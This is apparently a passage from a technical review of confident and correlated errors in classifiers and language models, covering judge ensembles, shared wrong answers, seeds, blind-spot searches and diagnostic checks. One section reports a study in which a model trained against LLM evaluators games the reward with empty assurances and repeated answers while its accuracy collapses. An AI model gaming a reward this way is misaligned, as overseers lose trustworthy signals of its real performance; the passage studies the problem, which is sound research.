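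They also bound how much a search can gain from the errors. If the average error has variance $v$ and roughly follows a bell curve, then the best-scoring of $K$ responses is overrated by at most

$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

on average, leaving aside any error that is the same for every response to the prompt. Take judges whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, the values used earlier to illustrate the variance of an average. With 64 responses the bound is 2.88 for one judge, 2.38 for five and 2.23 for an unlimited number. Raising the number of responses from 64 to 1,000 brings the unlimited ensemble's bound back to 2.88. A longer search can therefore undo everything that averaging gained.

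Afrin and Shihab found modest gains from combining the scores of five real judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and at least one solution was correct for 44 of the problems. The solution with the highest average score from the five judges was correct for 12. This was 2.8 percentage points better than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and none of the more elaborate rules for combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The judges came from three model families, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeds.

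### A rising reward with falling accuracy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems without giving it the right answers. An evaluator model read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". At first this worked almost as well as training on the true answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

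With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. The evaluator tended to favor such text whether or not the mathematics was right.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators built by different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again as the average reward kept climbing. The language model had learned to produce wording that most of the evaluators rewarded. Because models with different designs and training data shared this weakness, retraining one evaluator with new seeds would probably not remove it, although nobody tested this.

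A small amount of outside evidence did help. When the researchers showed the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems, accuracy fell only slightly, and with 10% it stayed stable. This fits the theory, because known answers provide information that the judges' own scores cannot.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the published answers of models on two leaderboards.

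| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The expected rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each and most of HuggingFace's have nine. Some wrong options are more attractive than others, so some of the excess is due to the questions more than to the models.

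Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their wrong answers. Two accurate models also shared more of their errors than two weak ones, even when their companies and designs differed. One possible reason is that better models no longer make the errors that were unique to each of them. Wrong answer keys would produce a similar trend, because accurate models would all give the true answer and be marked wrong.

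Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because every wrong answer they shared with the judge counted as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. A second model is therefore least reliable at catching the mistakes it shares with the first.

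### Questions that every model gets wrong

The all-wrong rate is a stricter measure than agreement between pairs of models. It limits the accuracy of any rule that picks one model's answer. Chen measured it in June 2026 on several kinds of question.

| Task | Questions | Missed by every model | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0% to 8.1%) |
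| Hard programming problems | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6% to 17.6%) |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2% to 22.0%) |

Only the mathematics figure covers all 67 models. The programming figure covers 18, and a panel of five language models marked the science answers.

For the mathematics problems, the number of models gives indirect evidence about seeds. Each model is one draw from the training runs its developer might have made. If the average $e(x)$ across the 67 models were 0.9, all of them would miss a given problem less than once in a thousand trials. The average is therefore probably above 0.9 for the 17 problems that they all missed. This calculation assumes that the developers trained their models independently, but many of the 67 are related, so it somewhat overstates the evidence.

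The 17 problems are also more than a smooth pattern of overlapping errors would produce. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations, and it predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The predicted and observed rates matched for pairs of models, but the gap between them widened steadily as the group grew, as Chen's model of shared failure predicts.

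These shared failures could come from a region the models never learned, but grading errors could also cause them. An early version of Chen's grading program misread long-winded answers, which shifted one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points before he fixed the program.

The form of the question had a large effect on the all-wrong rate. The science questions came from a multiple-choice test, and in that form at least one of the 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% and the ten shared failures appeared. Guessing explains at least part of this difference. If 52 models each chose among four options at random, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about 3 in 10 million. A low all-wrong rate on a multiple-choice test therefore does not show that any of the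 models could produce the answer.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If that figure is the share choosing the most popular wrong option, chance alone would make it fairly high when few models fail. Two models guessing among three wrong options would average 67%, which would make the result less striking than it looks beside Kim and colleagues' figures.

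A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together.

For retraining, though, the vote should be compared with the average model rather than the best one, because reruns of one model are usually about equally accurate. The 15 models here varied much more, from 57.7% to 90.5% in accuracy, and weak models outvoted strong ones. Their average accuracy was 74.6%, and the vote beat it by almost 10 points. The models' errors overlapped heavily, but enough of them differed for voting to correct many.

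All 15 models missed the same five questions, but these errors are poor evidence of regions the models never learned. One question was about a document that the researchers had not supplied, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a specific answer instead. This tendency may be a real weakness common to all 15, but two questions are too few to establish it.

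Chen's group included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the legal study used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have released stronger models since. Adding a model to a group can lower the all-wrong rate on a fixed set of questions but can never raise it. If newer models were added to Chen's 67, the whole group would therefore be wrong on at most 17 of his 330 mathematics problems. Newer models should make fewer errors overall, but if the trend Kim and colleagues found continues, they will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

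### Asking one model again

Repeated sampling takes the least computation of the three designs. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling to test how stable confident errors are. They put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They called a wrong answer confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

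The base models made few confident errors, between 38 and 104 each, but further training multiplied the number by 10 to 35. In one family, the count rose from 63 in the base model to 258, 621 and 852 after three successive stages of training. Some of the paper's counts differ between tables, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the increase appears in every family. The errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, where the base model had often been wrong but with low confidence. The gaps in a model's knowledge may therefore exist before further training, which then makes the wrong answers confident.

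The researchers drew ten more answers to each question on which a further-trained model had made a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the model gave the same wrong name again. The researchers also measured how much a model's sampled answers varied in meaning. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well for base models, scoring 0.78 where guessing scores 0.5, but it scored 0.51 for the further-trained models. Taking a vote over ten samples removed only 6.8% of one model's confident errors.

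Huang and colleagues' sampling method made repetition likely. They sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so whenever one token had more than 90% by itself, the model had to choose it. Many answers with an average token probability of 0.95 consist mostly of such tokens. The 68.4% therefore partly reflects how confident the model already was.

Even with freer sampling, the test would reveal little about the effect of seeds, because every sample comes from the same weights. If the worst of the 100 copies of BERT had been tested again on sentences with subject and object swapped, it would have repeated its errors, and the results wouldn't have shown that another copy could get most of those sentences right. A recurring answer shows what one trained model tends to output, so it can't distinguish an $e(x)$ of 0.1 from an $e(x)$ of 1.

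Chen compared repeated samples from one model with answers from different models. On a difficult multiple-choice test, errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated samples from the best model and 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. With three answers in each group, the group of different models was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

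Resampling is more informative when the answer changes. If a model gives several different answers to one question, none of them is much more likely than the others, and a vote or a new seed has a fair chance of correcting the error. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, only retraining can show whether the error is specific to that training run or common to all runs.

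## Finding missed regions and repairing them

Most of the studies so far started from known errors. More often, a team has a trained classifier, a large collection of unlabelled inputs and enough money to label a few hundred of them. Teams usually label the inputs on which the classifier is least confident. This finds many errors, nearly all of them close to a boundary. The white dog, with its confidence of 0.9999, would rank almost last. Choosing inputs on which retrained models disagree also misses errors like this one, because the retrained models usually repeat them.

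Random sampling is as likely to pick a given white dog as any other input, but it finds rare regions slowly. If a missed region contains 1% of the inputs, there is a 37% chance that labeling 100 random inputs will include none from that region.

### A search among confident predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search for confident errors that uses only the classifier's predictions and confidence, not its weights or training data. The user picks a critical class, such as "cat", for which a wrong prediction would be harmful. The search covers every input the classifier assigns to this class with confidence above 0.65. It assumes that the errors cluster and that the available features can distinguish the clusters, even if the classifier ignores those features.

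The first step divides the confident predictions into groups. A standard pattern-mining algorithm lists candidate patterns, each a combination of simple conditions on the features, such as "white fur and a long nose". Each pattern has a penalty, which is low if the pattern is short and the inputs that fit it resemble one another, in features and confidence, more than they resemble other inputs. The method repeatedly picks the pattern that covers the most ungrouped inputs relative to its penalty, until every input belongs to a group.

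The second step decides which group to label from next. This is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Labelling a random input from a group pays 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, minus a charge for the label. After one label from each group, the search always picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \sum_j n_j}{n_i}}$$

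where $\bar u_i$ is the group's average payout so far and $n_i$ is the number of labels from it. The second term favours groups with few labels. Suppose, ignoring the charge, that 10 labels from one group revealed 6 errors, 40 from another revealed 2, and 2 from a third revealed none. The values are 1.49, 0.49 and 1.99, so the next label comes from the third group, which the search has barely explored.

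Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight, because the search uses up the unlabelled inputs in a group with many errors. If a group had 40 unlabelled inputs just after an earlier label and has 20 now, that earlier result has a weight of one half in both the average and $n_i$.

They tested the method on three collections of text and on photographs of cats and dogs, and could label up to 20% of the confident predictions. The main results are for decision trees. The groups concentrated the errors, as the entropy of the errors' distribution across groups was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. The bandit rule lost less reward than the rival rules on three of the four datasets and came a close second on the fourth.

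The experiment with photographs put the white-dog thought experiment into practice by training the classifier only on black dogs and non-black cats. Three of the resulting groups were white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The search sampled often from the two dog groups, until it ran out of chihuahuas, and less often from the white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. On these photographs, the full method also beat random sampling, low-confidence sampling and a search for the images least like the training data.

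### Errors that a search would find by chance

Maurer and Bennette's objection to fixed thresholds applies to this search, because about 35% of predictions just above 0.65 should be wrong anyway. They proposed comparing the number of errors found with the number that the confidences imply. For labelled inputs with confidences $c_1, \dots, c_B$, their standardized discovery ratio is

$$\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{b=1}^{B} (1 - c_b)}$$

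A ratio of 1 means that the search found only as many errors as the classifier's own confidence predicts.

The ratio of errors found to errors implied by the confidences can expose a missed region even in a classifier whose confidence is right on average. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.95 and gets 50 of them wrong, all on white dogs. Labeling 40 of them at random would find about two errors, as the confidences imply, for a ratio of about 1. A search that had learned to pick out white dogs would find 40 errors with the same number of labels, for a ratio of 20.

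Maurer and Bennette also built their own search. It rewards an error at confidence $c$ with $\ln(1/(1-c))$, which is 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 4.6 at 0.99, and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the errors found spread more widely over the data. On cat and dog photographs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of the bandit search. The bandit search did no better there than low-confidence sampling. On two of the three text collections, all the searches did about equally well.

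Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) ran a stricter retest in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*. They first rescaled each classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data, then ran each search 1,000 times with 50 labels per run. On two of three image datasets, including the cats and dogs, the bandit search and a later one by Bansal and Weld had ratios near 1. On the third, where the classifier had trained on colour photographs but was tested on grey ones, both searches reached about 2, but so did random sampling.

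Their new search did better. It measures how much an image's pixels must change before the predicted class changes, then selects for labeling the images that need unusually little change given the classifier's confidence. On the cat and dog images, it found four times as many errors as expected in the first 20 labels and more than twice as many in the first 50. The first six errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits a training set without black cats.

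This approach probably works best when a network has partly learned the right features. Bennette and colleagues suggest that a small change is enough when the network also responds weakly to evidence for the true class in the image, such as a dog's dark nose. The brightness example has no such evidence. Confidence depends only on brightness, so every image with the same confidence needs the same change in brightness, and white dogs would not stand out from white cats.

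### Blind spots planted on purpose

These tests cannot measure how many missed regions a search overlooks, because nobody knows how many an ordinary classifier has. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues therefore created missed regions deliberately in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). They generated simple pictures of shapes and trained networks to detect squares, but mislabeled every training picture of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. The trained networks then misclassified those kinds of picture almost every time.

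They compared four discovery methods, including their own, PlaneSpot. All four start from a fully labelled test set, which makes the task easier than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, who had to choose which labels to buy. PlaneSpot takes the images of one true class, compresses the network's features for them to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence in that class as a third, and looks for clusters. It then ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. PlaneSpot would easily find white dogs, because they would form a cluster of dog images to which the network assigns almost no probability of "dog".

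| Method | Share of planted blind spots found, synthetic pictures | Share found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The tests on photographs used COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and networks with planted blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Even the best method found fewer than half of these blind spots, although the criterion for success was more lenient than with the synthetic pictures. Blind spots were harder to find when a network had several or when they were more specific, and the methods often merged several into one.

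The planted errors are mislabelling errors in Meek's scheme. Regions that a network misses because of a data gap may look different in its features, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to these regions.

A labelled test set can't reveal a region that it doesn't contain. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) generates new inputs instead. A second network learns to compress the training images into short codes and to rebuild images from codes. Defuse makes small random changes to the codes to produce variants of the training images, and keeps the variants that the classifier gets wrong. It clusters these errors so that a person can check and label a whole cluster at once, then trains the classifier further on the labelled images. Defuse found that a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% test accuracy mistook certain 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs, and the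 further training corrected this without reducing test accuracy. But small changes to images of black dogs are unlikely to produce a white dog, so the method suits regions near the training data better than wide gaps.

### Removing and adding training examples

If a data gap causes an error, adding similar examples should correct it, and removing similar examples should create errors of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the effect of removal one training image at a time. In terms of the per-input error rate, the influence of a training image on a test image $x$ is

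$$e_{\text{without}}(x) - e_{\text{with}}(x)$$

or how much more often networks get $x$ wrong when the training image is missing. Measuring this directly would take a separate batch of training runs for every training image, which means millions of runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For every training image, they could then compare the networks that had seen it with those that had not. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100.

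In 1,641 pairs of ImageNet images, a single training image lowered the error rate on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. The pairs covered 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set), of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. When the reduction was above 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so these pairs provide little evidence about how a network learns a new kind of input.

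Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The affected images accounted for nearly all of the overall drop, so the damage was local. These figures are averages over many runs, so the drop comes from the missing images rather than unlucky seeds. The average error rate on the affected images was still only about 55%, so removing the closest matches made them harder to classify but did not make every run miss them.

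Adding examples has had more mixed results. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, collected confident errors by two language models, BERT and Llama 2, that they had fine-tuned as text classifiers. They asked people or a larger model, GPT-3.5, to guess why each error occurred and to write new labelled examples to test the guess. Training on these examples, which added about 2% to the training data, reduced the number of confident errors by 19.08% on average (22.37% with examples from GPT-3.5 and 15.78% with examples from people), so about four fifths remained. Accuracy stayed about the same.

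### Five seeds checked on every possible input

*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, October 2026) studied tasks small enough to count every error a repair removed or introduced. The researchers trained networks with a form so restricted that software can convert them into readable Python code. In the histogram task, the network replaces each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. This task has 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and the sorting task has 19,530 possible lists of one to six values drawn from five symbols. A list counts as a failure if the network gets any position in its answer wrong.

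One histogram network scored 100% on its sampled test set but answered "six" at every position for a list of seven 4s. Its code counted to seven correctly, but the network could output only answers that had appeared in its training data, and no training list contained seven copies of a value. A network trained on those data from any seed would fail on all six lists of seven identical values, so $e(x)$ is exactly 1 for them.

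Lee and colleagues tested another network of the same size on every list and found 42 failures. It failed on the six lists with seven copies of a value and on 36 of the 216 lists with six copies. "Six" was an available answer, so a missing answer cannot explain those 36 failures.

For the repair, they drew 45% of the training examples from a generator of lists with high counts. In 60% of those lists, all the values were identical, and in the rest, one value filled at least half the list. They then retrained the whole network at the same size with five seeds. They also tried six recipes for sorting, with five seeds each. The table gives the number of failures over all possible lists, with seed numbers as column headings. The figure after each recipe is the share of special examples.

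| Training data | Mean | 13877 | 27983 | 47389 | 51229 | 56543 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, high counts, 0.45 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorting, no special examples | 11.0 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Sorting, high counts, 0.45 | 47.8 | 76 | 47 | 33 | 34 | 49 |
| Sorting, high counts, 0.15 | 101.4 | 262 | 85 | 62 | 31 | 67 |
| Sorting, high counts, 0.30 | 229.8 | 579 | 128 | 397 | 29 | 16 |
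| Sorting, failure cases, 0.30 | 33.6 | 13 | 15 | 51 | 22 | 67 |
| Sorting, coverage, 0.30 | 15.0 | 68 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Sorting, coverage, 0.50 | 11.6 | 1 | 22 | 5 | 14 | 16 |

The histogram repair worked with every seed. With the first sorting recipe, all five networks learned to sort every list of six identical values correctly, as intended, but the average number of failures more than quadrupled. Lee and colleagues' analysis suggested that the repeated hard examples had displaced varied ordinary ones. The "coverage" recipes therefore kept a varied set of ordinary lists and added the special ones. On average, networks trained with these recipes did no better than those trained on the original data.

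Only one sorting network in about 30 exploratory runs had no failures, and the same seed produced 14 failures when the share of special examples rose to 0.50. Still, anyone who needed just one correct sorter could keep that network, because checking every possible list can identify it. The table doesn't show whether different seeds failed on the same lists, so it doesn't give $e(x)$ for sorting.

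Lee and colleagues also tried larger networks, more data and different training methods on other tasks. In the bracket tasks, the network labels each stage of a string of brackets as balanced, incomplete or invalid. In frequency ranking, it lists the distinct values in order of how often they occur. The next table shows the percentage of correct complete answers for brackets and of correct single output symbols for ranking.

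| Task and change | 13877 | 27983 | 47389 | 51229 | 56543 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket type, six layers | 97.55 | 97.20 | 90.15 | 96.05 | 94.95 |
| Two bracket types, six layers | 81.90 | 91.70 | 86.50 | 84.40 | 96.50 |
| Ranking, 20,000 examples requested | 80.90 | 81.78 | 82.40 | 81.84 | 81.97 |
| Ranking, 50,000 examples requested | 69.52 | 68.01 | 70.11 | 69.22 | 68.93 |
| Ranking, adaptive training method | 65.28 | 65.02 | 68.91 | 65.59 | 60.13 |
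| Ranking, cyclic temperature | 55.82 | 59.33 | 57.43 | 47.63 | 56.70 |

The best shallower networks scored 98.60% with one type of bracket and 95.75% with two, so extra depth barely helped. The comparison favors the shallower networks, because each of their scores is the best of 240 runs. For ranking, adding more ordinary examples lowered the score with every seed.

Handwritten programs of the same restricted form solve all of these tasks, so the form allows correct solutions. Those programs may need larger lookup tables than the trained networks had, but training was clearly a problem in at least one case. In a harder version of the histogram task, all five seeds scored above 99.89% during training, while the network could still blend several choices. Training then made each choice all-or-nothing, and the final scores were 32.01%, 92.10%, 77.28%, 96.90% and 100.00%.

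### Ensembles of models trained differently

A second model can correct a shared error if it was trained on different data or has a different inductive bias. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022) compared a ResNet-50 with other ImageNet models from a collection of 82 and counted the images that exactly one model of each pair got right. This number was smallest when the models differed only in their starting weights. It rose when they differed in training settings such as the learning rate, then in network design, then in training objective, and was highest when they were trained on different datasets.

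ResNet-50 alone classified 76.5% of images correctly, and ALIGN, which learned from images paired with text, classified 75.5% correctly. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 83.4%, about 7 points above ResNet-50 alone. The main comparison included only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so the gains did not come from adding a much better model.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute the gain to specialisation. CLIP, another such model, was more confident than ResNet-50 on many images that only CLIP got right, often of man-made objects, while ResNet-50 was more confident on many that only it got right, often of nature. Two ResNet-50 networks with different starting weights did not specialise in this way, and their features overlapped more. When the researchers pooled the features of two models and kept the most varied, they needed 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy if the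 models differed only in starting weights, but 512 if the models had been trained on different datasets.

A network retrained with a new seed learns from the same examples with the same inductive biases. ALIGN was trained on examples that were not in ResNet-50's training data, and its objective rewarded matching pictures to descriptions, so features useless for one model's task could be useful for the other's. The models that differed most from ResNet-50 usually differed in both dataset and objective, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that different models tend to make different errors. The two coral models in *ReefNet* often disagreed on confident errors, and Chen's language models shared fewer errors with one another than repeated samples from one model did.

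An ensemble that averages probabilities can still be wrong when one of its networks has learned the missed region. Suppose one network gives a white dog a 0.9999 probability of being a cat, while a second network, which has seen white dogs, gives it 0.01. The average is 0.505, so the ensemble still answers "cat". If the first network had given 0.90, the average would be 0.455 and the answer would be right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that they had to rescale each model's confidence to get the best results from their ensembles.

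### A diagnostic procedure

These findings suggest a series of checks for anyone who has found a confident error, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The studies support the individual checks, but none tested the whole series.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Have several people relabel the input | They reject the recorded label | Label error |
| | They disagree with one another | Ambiguous input |
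| Retrain with several seeds | $e(x)$ well below 1, with low confidence | Near-boundary error |
| | $e(x)$ well below 1, with high confidence | Different runs learn different rules |
| | $e(x)$ near 1 | Cause common to the runs |
| Look for similar training examples | There are few or none | Data gap |
| | The network fits them, but their labels are wrong | Mislabelled training data |
| | Their labels are right, but the network gets them wrong | Limited capacity, missing features or a training failure |
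| | Their labels are right and the network fits them | Memorised examples, or too few to establish a rule |
| Train a larger network on the same data | $e(x)$ falls | The small network's capacity, or difficulty in training it |
| Add correctly labelled examples from the region | $e(x)$ falls on other examples from the region | Data gap |
| | The network fits the new examples but not others like them | Memorisation |
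| | The network cannot fit even the new examples | Limited capacity, missing features or a training failure |

It helps to collect a few dozen similar inputs before retraining, because one input isn't enough to tell whether the error extends across a region. Ten seeds are enough to distinguish an $e(x)$ of 0.5 from one near 1, but even ten failures in a row are consistent with one seed in four succeeding. If the classifier started from a pretrained model, the pretraining seed should vary too if compute allows. Otherwise, an error specific to one pretrained model will look unavoidable.

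The search for similar training examples should not rely only on the network's own features. If the network represents photographs by brightness, the nearest matches to a white dog will be white cats, all correctly labelled and perfectly fitted. A person, or a model trained on other data, is more likely to detect that the training set has no white dogs.

When a larger network succeeds where a smaller one failed, the smaller one may still have had enough capacity. Inoue's network improved when he increased its hidden units from 10 to 100, yet five well-placed units are enough for his task. Training the small network with a different activation function or learning rate can help distinguish too little capacity from poor training. If one such run succeeds, training caused the original failure.

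Anyone adding examples should hold some back for testing and recheck performance everywhere else, since most of Lee and colleagues' sorting recipes did more harm than good. Plumb and colleagues also cite evidence that repairing one blind spot often makes others worse. Training a comparison network with the same number of extra examples from the original source is also useful, because if both networks improve equally, the gain may have little to do with the region.

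### Systems that let confident predictions through

Many systems save money by doing less work when a prediction is confident. Inoue's method stops after one prediction if that prediction's confidence is at least 99.99%, and otherwise continues until one class has a clear lead. In the brightness example, it would make one or two predictions for the white dog and all three for the grey dog.

For an ensemble over seeds, this reduces accuracy very little, because another run rarely corrects a confident error. On ImageNet, Inoue's method averaged 5.36 predictions per image instead of 20, and the error rate rose only from 28.04% to 28.12%.

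In a cascade, a small model answers the inputs on which it is confident and passes the rest to a larger model or a person. The larger model or person might well have corrected the small model's confident errors, but those are never passed on. In Inoue's test of AlexNet with GoogLeNet, GoogLeNet also corrected some of AlexNet's more confident errors, so a cascade that sent it only the 60% of images on which AlexNet was least confident would have lost part of the gain. Similarly, a person who reviews only predictions with confidence below 0.9 will see the grey dogs but none of the white ones.

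Retraining on the reviewed cases can leave the gap in place. Those cases are all inputs on which the classifier was uncertain, so the training set gains more grey dogs but still has no white ones. The system still appears to be improving because the error rate among reviewed cases falls.

A random check of the confident predictions avoids this problem. If 0.5% of them fall in a missed region, a random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Once reviewers find that first error, they can look for similar ones, for instance by labelling other photographs of white animals that the classifier accepted without review.
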